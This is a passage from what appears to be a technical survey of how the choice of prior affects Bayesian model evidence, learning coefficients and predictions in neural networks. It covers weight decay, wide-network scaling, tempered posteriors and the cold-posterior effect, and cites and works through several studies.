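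√(1 + ns²) · exp(−(z²/2) · ns²/(1 + ns²)),

where z = 3 is the number of standard errors.

| Prior standard deviation of the slope | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 18 to 1 against zero |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 for zero |
| 10 | 11 to 1 for zero |
| 100 | 111 to 1 for zero |

An analyst who widens the prior to be neutral ends up with strong evidence for the simpler model, because a wide prior puts most of its mass on large slopes that the data exclude and leaves little near 0.03. Making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as much data while the estimate stays three standard errors from zero.

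Prior width can also change the odds between regions of a single model. Suppose the optimal set is made of straight valleys that extend as far as the prior does. Widening the prior by a factor s in every direction divides the evidence from a valley by s for each constrained direction, while the free directions have no effect. Valleys with fewer constrained directions therefore gain relative to the others, as they would if n were multiplied by s². If the crossover between two valleys was at a million observations, a prior ten times as wide moves it to ten thousand. A wider prior thus strengthens the preference for a low learning coefficient.

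### A bound from the prior mass near the truth

One can limit the prior's cost at a given sample size without relying on the asymptotic formula. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, prove a bound for a Bayesian learner whose model contains the true distribution. In terms of v(ε), the prior mass of parameters with K below ε, it says that

expected excess loss per observation ≤ ε + (1/n) log(1/v(ε))

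for every n and every positive ε.

The proof uses the fact that the evidence is an integral of non-negative terms, so discarding every parameter with K above ε can only lower it. By Jensen's inequality, averaging over the remaining parameters adds at most ε per observation to the negative log evidence. Restricting the integral to these parameters also adds log(1/v(ε)) once, because they hold only a share v(ε) of the prior.

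For a single slope with true value zero and a uniform prior between −1 and 1, v(ε) is √(2ε). The best choice is ε = 1/(2n), which limits the total excess loss over 10,000 observations to 5.1. The exact expected value is 3.9. More generally, if v(ε) = Cε^λ, the bound on the total is

λ log n + λ − λ log λ − log C.

The bound has the same leading term as the free energy formula, and the prior appears in the constant term C. Dividing the prior density near the optimal set by 1,000 raises the bound by 6.9 in total, or 0.0007 per observation at n = 10,000.

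The bound is most useful when λ is unknown or the asymptotic formula doesn't yet apply, because calculating it requires only the prior mass at one value of ε. Suppose a network's prior gives the parameters with K below 0.01 a total mass of e^(−50,000). The bound is then 5.01 per observation with 10,000 observations, which is a weak guarantee, but it falls to 0.015 with ten million.

Feder and colleagues recommend a nearly uniform prior over the parameters, and say that their approach places less emphasis on the choice of prior than PAC-Bayes bounds do, which are another family of guarantees that compare the posterior with the prior. But v(ε) is a prior mass, so their guarantee weakens whenever the prior puts little mass near the truth. Their bound also averages over all n predictions. Their version for the last prediction alone replaces the prior mass with the posterior mass, which is harder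 to know in advance.

Bhattacharya and colleagues' bounds on the noise-free evidence also hold at finite n. They confirm the growth rate, but because their constants are unspecified, they can't be used to find the sample size at which a crossover occurs.

### How fast the prior stops affecting predictions

A prior can change the free energy permanently by a constant and still have almost no effect on the next prediction. Watanabe (2015), in *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design*, calculates the size of this effect for regular models. Replacing one smooth positive prior with another changes the average generalisation loss by an amount of order 1/n², whereas the loss itself exceeds its minimum by about d/(2n). On a particular dataset, the change is approximately

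(1/n) · (ŵ − w₀) · (gradient of the log prior ratio at ŵ),

where ŵ is the estimate and w₀ the best parameter. Since ŵ − w₀ is of order 1/√n, the change is of order n^(−3/2). It is larger than the average change because it can have either sign and mostly cancels over datasets.

For a single slope a₀, replacing a flat prior with a normal one of standard deviation s changes the average loss by

(a₀²/(2s⁴) − 1/s²)/n².

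With a true slope of ½ and 10,000 observations, a standard normal prior lowers the average loss by about 9 × 10⁻⁹. On a single dataset where the estimate is one standard error too high or too low, the prior changes the loss by about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Both changes are small compared with the leading excess of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With ten observations, the same formula gives an average reduction of about 0.009, compared with a leading excess of 0.05. The prior helps on average as long as the true slope is less than about 1.4 prior standard deviations from zero.

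Watanabe uses these results to choose priors. Minimising the cross-validation loss or WAIC asymptotically selects the prior with the lowest average generalisation loss, but not the one best for the dataset at hand. Maximising the evidence does not, in general, select either prior.

The theorem excludes singular models, and the crossing K = a²b² shows why that matters. Adding one observation changes the crossing's noise-free free energy by different amounts under the uniform and truncated normal priors compared earlier. The difference is of order 1/(n(log n)²) instead of 1/n². At n = 10,000 it is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, almost ninety times the average change for the single slope. The difference is only 1.5% of ½/n, the leading term of the excess loss, but that percentage shrinks like 1/(log n)², so more data reduces it very slowly.

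### Models with many unresolved parameters

A regular model can also be far from its asymptotic behaviour. Suppose K = ½(a² + η²b²), where a and b lie between −1 and 1 and η is 10⁻¹⁰. The learning coefficient is 1, because both parameters affect the predictions. But the effect of b is too weak to detect until nη² is about 1, which takes 10²⁰ observations. Below that number, the free energy grows like ½ log n, as in a singular model with one free direction, and the posterior for b nearly matches the prior.

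Such models are common in science, according to *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022). Their parameter combinations often differ in importance by a factor of 10¹⁰, so resolving them all would require repeating the experiment 10²⁰ times. For comparison, *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) puts the total output of the Large Hadron Collider at about 10¹⁸ bits.

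To measure the effect of a prior in this situation, Abbott and Machta modeled a radioactive source as a mixture of substances that decay at unknown rates, observed at 26 times with a fixed amount of noise. With three rates, all the priors they tried gave reasonable fits. With 26 rates, Jeffreys' prior moved the average posterior prediction more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit. An experimenter using that prior would expect to learn less than one bit from the data.

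The failure comes from Jeffreys' prior rather than overfitting, since the extra rates barely affect the predictions. The prior measures volume in all 26 dimensions, including those the data can't resolve, and this volume varies enormously across the parameter space. When there are as many observation times as rates, the prior density is proportional to the product of all pairwise differences between the transformed rates e^(−k). With 26 rates there are 325 pairs, so halving every difference divides the density by about 10⁹⁸.

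A simpler example has one parameter θ that the data can measure and d − 1 others that are too small to measure, whose ranges widen in proportion to θ. Jeffreys' prior for θ is then proportional to θ^(d−1). If d is 26 and the measured value of θ is 10, with a standard error of 1, the posterior mean under this prior is about 12.

Jeffreys' prior is an extreme choice, but other priors can have the same problem. Abbott and Machta also tried independent log-normal priors on the decay rates. Scientists often use such priors for positive quantities. With many rates, they did better than Jeffreys' prior, but their performance also declined as the number of rates grew.

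Mattingly and colleagues propose choosing the prior under which the experimenter would learn the most from the planned experiment. They treat only regular models, and emphasise that the posterior becomes independent of any smooth prior only in the limit of infinite data. At finite n, their optimal prior almost always consists of a finite number of points. When data are scarce, most of these points lie on the edges of the parameter space, where some parameters take extreme values and the model is simpler. In the decay model, Abbott and Machta found that the amount learned with this prior was essentially the same for any number of rates above three.

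This prior depends on how much data the experimenter plans to collect. For a single toss of a coin with unknown bias, it puts probability ½ on a coin that always lands heads and ½ on one that always lands tails. After one toss, the posterior puts all its probability on one of these coins, so a second toss with the other result would have probability zero. As the planned number of tosses grows, the prior spreads its probability over more points and approaches Jeffreys' prior. If the experimenter collects far more data than planned, the points are too far apart, and the posterior can settle only on the one that best approximates the truth.

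## Priors that strengthen with the data or the network

The free energy formula describes a fixed model and prior as n grows. In practice, people often tighten the prior or train a larger network as they collect more data. The prior's contribution can then grow as fast as the data's, so it is no longer a constant-order term.

### Weight decay

Most neural-network training uses weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In its simplest form, it minimises

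Lₙ(w) + (γ/2)‖w‖²,

where Lₙ is the average negative log-likelihood on the sample and γ sets the strength of the decay. Multiplying by −n and exponentiating gives the likelihood times e^(−nγ‖w‖²/2). The second factor is proportional to a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/(nγ) for each weight. With γ = 0.01, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 at ten thousand observations and 0.01 at a million. To keep the standard deviation fixed at s, γ would have to fall as 1/(ns²).

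A fixed γ therefore belongs with the loss in the asymptotic theory, because both are multiplied by n. Suppose the true slope in the regression y = abx + noise is c = ½. Two parameters that give this slope are a = 1, b = ½ and a = b ≈ 0.71. Under a fixed standard normal prior, the log prior odds favour the second by 0.125 at every sample size. With γ = 0.01, they favour it by 12.5 at ten thousand observations and by 1,250 at a million.

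The fixed prior leaves a curve of optimal parameters, ab = c, with λ = ½. With the fixed penalty, the function to minimise is

½(ab − c)² + (γ/2)(a² + b²).

For a given product p = ab, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|p|, which requires a and b to have equal size. The minimum is then the lowest point of ½(p − c)² + γ|p|. If c is greater than γ, that point is p = c − γ, so the optimal set shrinks to two isolated points,

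a = b = √(c − γ) and a = b = −√(c − γ).

At each point, the curvature is 2(c − γ) across the old curve and 2γ along it. Both are positive, so each point is an ordinary quadratic minimum in two dimensions, with coefficient 1. If c is below γ, the only minimum is a = b = 0, again with coefficient 1. If c equals γ, the minimum at zero is quartic in one direction, so the coefficient is ¾.

A coefficient of 1 would normally mean a complexity penalty of log n, but here the prior density also changes with n. Near the two points, its normalising factor grows in proportion to n and cancels the penalty. With sampling noise left out, the free energy for large nγ is approximately

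n(γc − γ²/2) + ½ log((c − γ)/γ).

At n = 10,000 with c = ½ and γ = 0.01, this is 51.4, compared with 4.9 under a fixed standard normal prior. The fitted slope is 0.49, and more data will not correct it.

### How training recipes set weight decay

People usually train large networks with an optimiser such as AdamW. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay coefficient, and then takes a step based on the loss gradient divided by the gradient's typical size. Because of that division, γ doesn't correspond exactly to a Gaussian prior, but one can still compare how γ changes with the amount of data.

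Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that AdamW's weights are a moving average of roughly the last 1/(ηγ) updates. They trained two image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet ranging from 80,000 to 1.28 million images, and a 124-million-parameter language model on a quarter, half and all of a text dataset. The best averaging time, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant across dataset sizes. A pass through a larger dataset takes more steps, so at a fixed batch size and learning rate the best weight decay γ falls as 1/n. The same scaling would keep a Gaussian prior fixed, although Wang and Aitchison derive it from the averaging of updates.

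Language-model developers commonly leave γ at 0.1, according to *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's experiments, which used each piece of text only once, the best averaging time, as a fraction of the training run, fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tokens (word fragments) per parameter. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, this implies that the best γ falls as 1/√n for a model of fixed size, and as 1/n for a model that grows in proportion to the data. The best γ grows in proportion to the batch size. The gains from tuning γ can be small. For a model with 111 million parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, tuning reduced the loss from 2.810 to 2.805.

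The next table applies the three schedules to the simple penalty in y = abx + noise, starting from γ = 0.01 at ten thousand observations.

| How γ changes with n | γ at n = 10⁶ | Prior standard deviation | Fitted slope (true value 0.5) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 4,952 |
| as 1/√n | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.499 | 503 |
| as 1/n | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.4999 | 54 |

Watanabe's theorem covers only the 1/n schedule. Under that schedule, the free energy rises by 2.8 between ten thousand and a million observations, and most of that rise is the ½ log 100 = 2.3 expected when λ = ½. Under the 1/√n schedule, the error in the slope disappears as n grows, but nγ increases, so the posterior still concentrates on the two solutions with the smallest weights.

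### Two ways to scale the prior of a wide network

A network with one hidden layer of M units computes

f(x) = b₁ tanh(a₁·x) + … + b_M tanh(a_M·x).

Widening the network adds terms to the sum that gives its output f, so the prior on the output weights b must narrow to stop f from growing. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) compares the two standard ways to narrow the prior.

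The first gives each b a variance of 1/M, so the typical size of f stays the same as M grows. By the central limit theorem, the values of f at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal, which makes f a Gaussian process. Its covariance function, or kernel, specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. To fit a fixed dataset, each output weight needs to move by only about 1/M, which is small compared with its prior standard deviation of 1/√M. The data can therefore be fitted without changing the hidden weights, and in the limit their posterior equals their prior, as *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows. The kernel depends on the inputs but not on the labels. *Lecture notes* (2026) gives this as the reason the limit cannot describe feature learning, in which hidden units adapt to the task.

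The second choice, called mean-field scaling, gives each b a variance of 1/M², so that f is an average over units. Under the prior, f shrinks towards zero as M grows. It can reach an ordinary size only if most of the units deviate from their typical values together, and the prior probability of this falls exponentially in M. If the dataset stayed fixed while M grew, the prior would eventually overwhelm the likelihood.

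Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, prevent this by multiplying the log-likelihood by M. They prove that the prior cost of a function h, divided by M, is then

the minimum over kernels κ of [½‖h‖²_κ + I(κ)],

where ‖h‖_κ measures how hard it is to build h with the kernel κ, and I(κ) is the cost of moving the hidden weights to produce that kernel. In the Gaussian-process limit κ is fixed, and only the first term remains. With mean-field scaling, the network can change its kernel if this makes the function cheap enough to be worthwhile. Papagiannouli and colleagues show that the best kernel differs from the Gaussian-process one whenever the training labels are not all zero.

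A linear network with two inputs and two outputs makes the difference easy to calculate. Let one target map send (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, 3x₂) and another send it to (4.24x₁, 0). The squares of the coefficients add up to 18 in both cases. If the hidden weights have standard normal priors, the Gaussian-process limit gives both maps the same log prior cost of 9. For mean-field scaling, each nonzero coefficient t contributes

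the minimum over r of [t²/(2r) + ½(r − 1 − log r)]

per hidden unit, where r is the strength of the kernel in that direction. The total is 3.8M for the first map and 3.0M for the second. With 100 hidden units, the prior favours the second map by about 83 in log odds, because it uses only one input direction and the hidden weights can all line up with it.

At a width of 100, the prior has a smooth positive density over the four entries of the map, so the learning coefficient λ is 2 for either target and either scaling. The complexity penalty at ten thousand observations is therefore 18.4 in all four cases. With mean-field scaling, the constant-order term is close to 300 even for the map where it is smaller. The four cases differ only in terms that the leading-order theory omits, and the size of such terms is a central issue in the 2026 argument over overparameterised networks.

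### When data and parameters grow together

The constant-order term has a separate contribution from each parameter, so it grows with n if the number of parameters does. Suppose an analyst fits a separate slope to each group of ten observations, and all the true slopes are zero. Changing the prior standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the expected free energy by 2.2 per slope, or 0.22 per observation. More data does not reduce the increase per observation as long as each slope still gets only ten observations.

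In a neural network, the parameters interact, and the prior's effect depends on which quantities grow. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) solved the case of linear networks whose width M, number of input dimensions and number of training examples n all grow in proportion. They gave each weight a Gaussian prior with variance s² divided by the number of connections into its neuron, and mainly studied posteriors that fit the training data exactly. Such posteriors leave the network's predictions uncertain only if there are fewer examples than input dimensions, because then some input directions never appear in training.

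The average prediction is the same for every s. The variance v of the predictions in unseen directions does depend on s. For one hidden layer, their result can be written as

1 − v/s⁴ = (n/M)(1 − S/v),

where S is the value of v that the fitted coefficients in the seen directions would suggest. In the Gaussian-process limit, n/M is zero and v is simply s⁴. The table takes S = 1.

| Examples per hidden unit, n/M | v with s = ½ | v with s = 1 | v with s = 2 |
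|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.01 |

If width and data grow in a fixed ratio, the prior's effect on v stays the same as n grows. If the data grow faster than the width, v approaches S. The network can learn the scale of its predictions in unseen directions because the same output weights multiply the coefficients in every direction. Once there are more examples than input dimensions, the data cover every direction, and the prior no longer affects the noise-free predictions.

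Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, derived exact formulas for linear networks of any width and depth. For a large dataset and a network much wider than either its depth or the dataset size, with s = 1, the posterior depends on one combination of these quantities, which they call the effective depth:

(number of hidden layers) × n/M.

If S = 4, v rises from 1 at an effective depth of 0 to 2.2 at an effective depth of 1 and 3.6 at an effective depth of 10, and it approaches 4 as the effective depth grows. Therefore, v keeps its prior value of 1 if the width goes to infinity first, but tends to 4 if width, depth and data grow in proportion. At finite depth, choosing the s that maximises the evidence gives the same result, and this choice makes the prior depend on the data. With one hidden layer and S = 4, the evidence is highest at s² = 2.

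Theorists have so far relied on approximations for deep nonlinear networks. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) describe a single-output network of this kind using at most one adjustable number per hidden layer. They compared their predictions with samples from the posteriors of networks with up to about ten layers, trained on around a thousand examples. The agreement was very good overall but worsened when depth and dataset size were both large. In their theory, mean-field scaling improves generalisation mainly by reducing the variance of the predictions, with a smaller effect on the average prediction.

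A network with about d inputs and d hidden units has about d² weights in its first layer, so its parameter count grows faster than its width. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets of about d² examples. A "teacher" network with random weights generates the data, and a "student" network of the same design learns from that data, using the true distribution of the teacher's weights as its prior.

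With few observations per parameter, only the mean and variance of the prior matter, so a student whose prior allows each hidden weight to be only 1 or −1 has the same prediction error as one with Gaussian weights. Beyond a critical amount of data, the student begins to identify the teacher's individual weights, and the error depends on the full shape of the prior. The prior matters more with more data here because knowing that a weight is either 1 or −1 helps only once the data are informative enough about that weight. Practical algorithms may not reach the solution that identifies the weights. In the experiments of Barbier and colleagues, the sampler for two-valued weights got stuck, and with Gaussian weights the training time could grow exponentially with d.

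### Tempering and the effective sample size

Raising the likelihood to a power β gives a tempered posterior. With sampling noise left out, its normalising constant is

∫ e^(−nβK(w)) φ(w) dw,

which is the ordinary noise-free evidence with n replaced by nβ. The complexity penalty becomes λ log(nβ) − (m − 1) log log(nβ), and a crossover that would have come at n = 10⁶ comes at 10⁷ if β is 0.1. In this sense, nβ is the effective sample size.

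The substitution is not exact for real data. In the resolved coordinates used in Watanabe's proof, the log-likelihood ratio had the form t − √t ξ, with t = n u^(2k). After tempering, t becomes nβ u^(2k), and the expression becomes

t − √β √t ξ.

The factor √β would not appear with a real sample of size nβ. Suppose we estimate one slope from 100 observations with unit noise and set β = 100. The posterior standard deviation falls to about 0.01, as it would with 10,000 observations, but the estimate is still typically off by 0.1.

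When β changes with n, the prior drops out only if nβ keeps growing. The table shows how this affects two regions with equal losses and multiplicities but coefficients that differ by ½.

| β | Effective sample size at n = 10⁶ | Growth of the odds for the lower coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | √n |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | √n |
| 1/log n | 72,000 | √(n/log n) |
| 1/√n | 1,000 | n^(1/4) |
| 10/n | 10 | none |

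Researchers use β = 1/log n to estimate λ. Differentiating λ log(nβ) with respect to β shows that the tempered average of nK is about λ/β. With this β, the average is about λ log n, which matches the excess loss Levine gives for the estimator.

At a fixed n, the posterior becomes the prior as β falls to zero. Raising β without limit concentrates the posterior on the parameters that best fit the sample. If many parameters fit it equally well, the prior still affects how the posterior weights them, as in the linear networks above that fit the data exactly.

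The "cold posteriors" in many Bayesian deep-learning experiments raise the prior, as well as the likelihood, to a power β above 1. A normal prior's variance then falls from s² to s²/β, which can reduce the effective sample size. In a regression whose slope is a product of D weights and whose true slope is zero, the sample size n and the prior width s matter only through n·s^(2D). Replacing n by nβ and s² by s²/β multiplies that quantity by β^(1−D). With ten weights and β = 10, the effective sample size, measured relative to the prior's width, falls by a factor of a billion.

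Approximating the posterior can also strengthen the prior's influence. A common method, mean-field variational inference (unrelated to mean-field scaling), replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in which the weights are independent and normal. Zhang and Randrianarisoa study this method for linear networks with one hidden layer, under the prior scaling that leads to a Gaussian process. They show that for any fixed dataset, the approximation's average prediction is exactly zero once the network is wide enough. As the width grows, the approximation's predictions return to the prior's, while the true posterior still reflects the data.

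Increasing β with the width M counteracts this, but the average prediction and the variance need different growth rates. With the right constants, the average matches that of the true posterior if β grows like √M, and the variance matches if β grows like M. But when β grows like M, the average becomes the plain least-squares prediction, with no shrinkage from the prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no β proportional to a power of M recovers both the average and the variance.

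## What experiments show when the prior is varied

The two experiments that test the free energy formula most closely each used a single prior, so they check how fast the complexity penalty grows but not how much a different prior would have changed the results. Other experiments vary the prior while keeping the data fixed, but they measure prediction errors instead of free energies.

### Tests of the free energy formula

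In Rao's six-parameter linear regressions, BIC's error should be linear in log n, with slope −(6 − r)/2, where r is the number of directions that affect the predictions. The measured slope was −2.50 for r = 1, compared with a predicted −2.5, and −0.44 for r = 5, compared with a predicted −0.5. When Rao replaced BIC's d/2 with the learning coefficient r/2, all six slopes were between 0.01 and 0.07.

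Rao used one normal prior throughout. A wider prior would have changed the intercepts of these lines and left the slopes almost the same. A narrower one could have changed the slopes too, because the sample sizes started at 50. Suppose the inputs and the noise have variance one, and the true parameter is drawn from a normal prior with standard deviation s, as in Rao's simulations. With n observations, the average penalty for each active direction is then ½ log(1 + ns²) plus a constant. Between 50 and 400 observations, its average slope against log n is 0.50 if s = 1 but only 0.29 if s = 0.1, although the learning coefficient is ½ per direction in both cases.

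Another of Rao's comparisons shows roughly how large the constant-order term is. Two models, one with three parameters and one with six, describe the same three-dimensional subspace. Their exact log evidences are −297.53 and −297.76, while the approximation based on λ gives −293.80 for both, an error of about 4. Rao's BIC values imply a sample size of about 200, at which the complexity penalty, λ log n, is 7.9. The omitted terms are therefore about half as large as the penalty.

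In the nonlinear test, Chen and colleagues' polygon experiment, the posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons close to the predicted sample size. At each sample size, they generated ten datasets, drew samples from each posterior and classified the samples by their number of corners. The prediction therefore held approximately for this network under a standard normal prior, even though it neglected the constants.

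That prior favours the pentagon because the hexagon needs larger weights. The optimal values that Chen and colleagues list imply that the prior density at the hexagon is about one-sixteenth of its density at a pentagon whose unused weights are zero. Doubling the prior's standard deviation would multiply the odds in favour of the hexagon by about 3.5, so the posterior would shift to the hexagon at a smaller sample size. A wider prior favours the region with the higher learning coefficient here because it penalises large weights less, whereas in the straight valleys of the earlier section it favoured the region with the lower one.

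The experiment concerns the posterior rather than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues have not seen stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

### Changing the initialisation scale

The parameter–function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. If we treat the distribution of the random initial weights as a prior, this map turns it into a prior over functions, where the probability of a function is the chance that a randomly initialized network computes it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed this prior while keeping the architecture and the data fixed.

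Their main network has ten layers of 40 tanh units and classifies strings of seven bits as 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew the weights from normal distributions with a scale σ between 1 and 8. They measured a function's complexity by applying a Lempel–Ziv compression measure to the list of its 128 outputs.

At σ = 1, random networks computed functions of every level of complexity about equally often. Since there are exponentially more complex functions than simple ones, a given simple function was far more probable than a given complex one. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions so outnumber simple ones that random networks were much more likely to compute a complex one.

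Mingard and colleagues then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made far more errors than those with σ = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly.

Both settings give smooth, positive prior densities, so every learning coefficient is the same under either. But the network has thousands of weights and only 64 examples, so the prior can still matter. Near zero, the narrower prior is eight times as dense for each weight, which adds log 8 per weight to the log prior density. The BIC penalty of ½ log n per weight is also log 8 at n = 64. The prior's contribution, which does not grow with n, can therefore be as large as the maximum complexity penalty possible under such a prior.

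The initialisation scale also changes where training starts, so we can't tell from the test errors alone whether the prior over functions was responsible. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had at each level of complexity, then multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. The resulting distribution was close to that of the trained networks for both values of σ, across several targets and training-set sizes.

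They found a similar pattern with images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, or on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, made more errors as σ and the number of layers increased. Error rates differed less between values of σ when they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels. They could not calculate the likelihoods for systems this large, so the evidence that the prior was responsible is weaker than for the seven-bit strings. With ReLU units, changing σ hardly affected the prior over functions, so the effect of changing a weight prior can depend heavily on the architecture.

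### Short Boolean formulas and weight decay

Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies a network simple enough that its weights can be read as a logical formula. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks whether certain inputs are on and others off, and the output is on if any hidden unit's condition holds. A final switch can reverse the output. The formula is an OR of ANDs, known as disjunctive normal form, and each nonzero first-layer weight adds one input or its negation to it. The smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights that can compute a function therefore equals the length of its shortest formula.

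For networks with four inputs, Mingard drew 100 million sets of weights uniformly at random. These weights produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions, and functions with short formulas generally came up far more often. However, parity functions, which report whether an odd number of chosen inputs are on, were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length.

Mingard then used seven inputs and sampled networks that fitted between 16 and 96 training examples, with and without weight decay. In this network, weight decay penalises every nonzero weight. It multiplies the posterior probability of a function whose shortest formula has length K by approximately e^(−γK), where γ is the strength of the decay. The data stay the same, so this changes the prior directly.

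One target was parity on four inputs, whose shortest formula has eight clauses and 32 terms. Without weight decay, the network reached 89% accuracy on the unseen inputs. With weight decay of γ = 0.01, it reached 100%, and its weights encoded the shortest formula. Parity on all seven inputs needs 448 terms, and the network didn't learn it with either prior. Its accuracy on the unseen inputs fell with more training examples.

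The reported weight-decay effect seems too large for the stated γ. If the penalty enters the sampler exactly as written in the thesis, γ = 0.01 raises the chance that an otherwise unconstrained weight is zero only from 33.3% to 33.6%. Mingard reports a large drop in the number of nonzero weights, so the penalty in the experiments was probably stronger than the formula implies, which makes the results better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

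### The cold-posterior effect

Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many weight settings, sampled from the posterior or an approximation to it. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that something is wrong with these networks' usual priors. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is 1 for the ordinary posterior and below 1 for a cold one.

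If the model, the prior and the sampling were all correct, T = 1 should predict best on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this for small networks on artificial data drawn from the prior. On real data, they found that predictions were better at lower temperatures. For a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 they were better than those from the ordinary posterior or a single network trained by SGD. For a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

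"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" suggests that the standard normal prior may cause the cold posterior effect, in which predictions improve when the posterior is sampled at a temperature below 1. A network drawn from this prior typically assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an unreasonable prior belief about a set of varied photographs. But the effect was present at every prior variance tested, and at a variance of 0.001 predictions were poor at all temperatures.

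Wenzel and colleagues also varied the amount of data, since the prior should matter most when n is small. As they reduced the training set, the ordinary posterior did deteriorate faster than SGD on film reviews, but it deteriorated more slowly on CIFAR-10. They called these results inconclusive, though they thought the prior was partly to blame.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, proposed a more specific fault. Common priors imply that labels are noisy, so a second person labelling the same image might well choose a different class. The labels in MNIST and CIFAR are much more reliable than that, and a cold posterior reflects this better. For Gaussian process regression, they showed that the posterior at any positive temperature equals the ordinary posterior under some modified prior. This equivalence is not exact for classification.

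*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) then challenged the effect itself with a much more computationally intensive experiment. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the whole training set at every step, run on 512 specialised processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the Bayesian average beat both SGD and ensembles of 50 separately trained networks in accuracy and log-likelihood. On film reviews, T = 1 was the best of the temperatures tested by both measures.

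Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmentation gives the network more information than the number of original images suggests, so a lower temperature may partly correct for the undercount.

They also varied the prior. Very small variances hurt predictions, but a wide range of larger ones worked well, and every variance they tried did better than SGD. On film reviews, they compared three families of prior, using 80 samples from a single run for each:

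| Prior on the weights | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.6% | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two normals | 86.3% | −0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 86.9% | −0.304 |

The differences are small, and one run per prior is not enough to rank the priors. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that predictions are insensitive to wide priors because the sampled networks already assign nearly all the probability to one answer, so making the weights larger changes the predicted probabilities very little. The weights do depend on the prior. The sampler's settings rely on the observation that in large networks the prior tends to determine the scale of the posterior. Predictions can therefore be insensitive to the prior even where the data have not overridden its effect on the weights.

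### Prior families and approximate inference

Few researchers have enough compute to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at this scale, and later results depend strongly on how the posterior is approximated. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) recount in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that heavy-tailed priors could improve predictions and weaken the cold-posterior effect. The 2022 study sampled the posterior with a stochastic-gradient method. In its additional experiments with mean-field variational inference, the results depended little on the prior.

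Cheng and colleagues extended this comparison to seven approximate methods. They used MNIST and FashionMNIST, which are sets of small greyscale images, and CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. They compared normal, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors, which have very different tails. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no finite variance. Temperatures ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, with three runs per setting. One method, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, ran only with the priors its software supported.

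The choice among these priors had little effect on accuracy, calibration or how performance changed with temperature, but the inference method had a large effect. The cold-posterior effect was strong under mean-field methods and much weaker under particle methods, which represent the posterior with a set of networks and use a repulsive force to keep them apart. The particle methods also gave the best predictions overall, often matching or beating SGD.

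Cheng and colleagues didn't use augmentation, so it cannot explain the effect they saw. They point to *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), which found that the mean-field approximation can make predictions too uncertain even when it underestimates uncertainty about the weights. Lowering the temperature partly corrects the excess uncertainty in the predictions.

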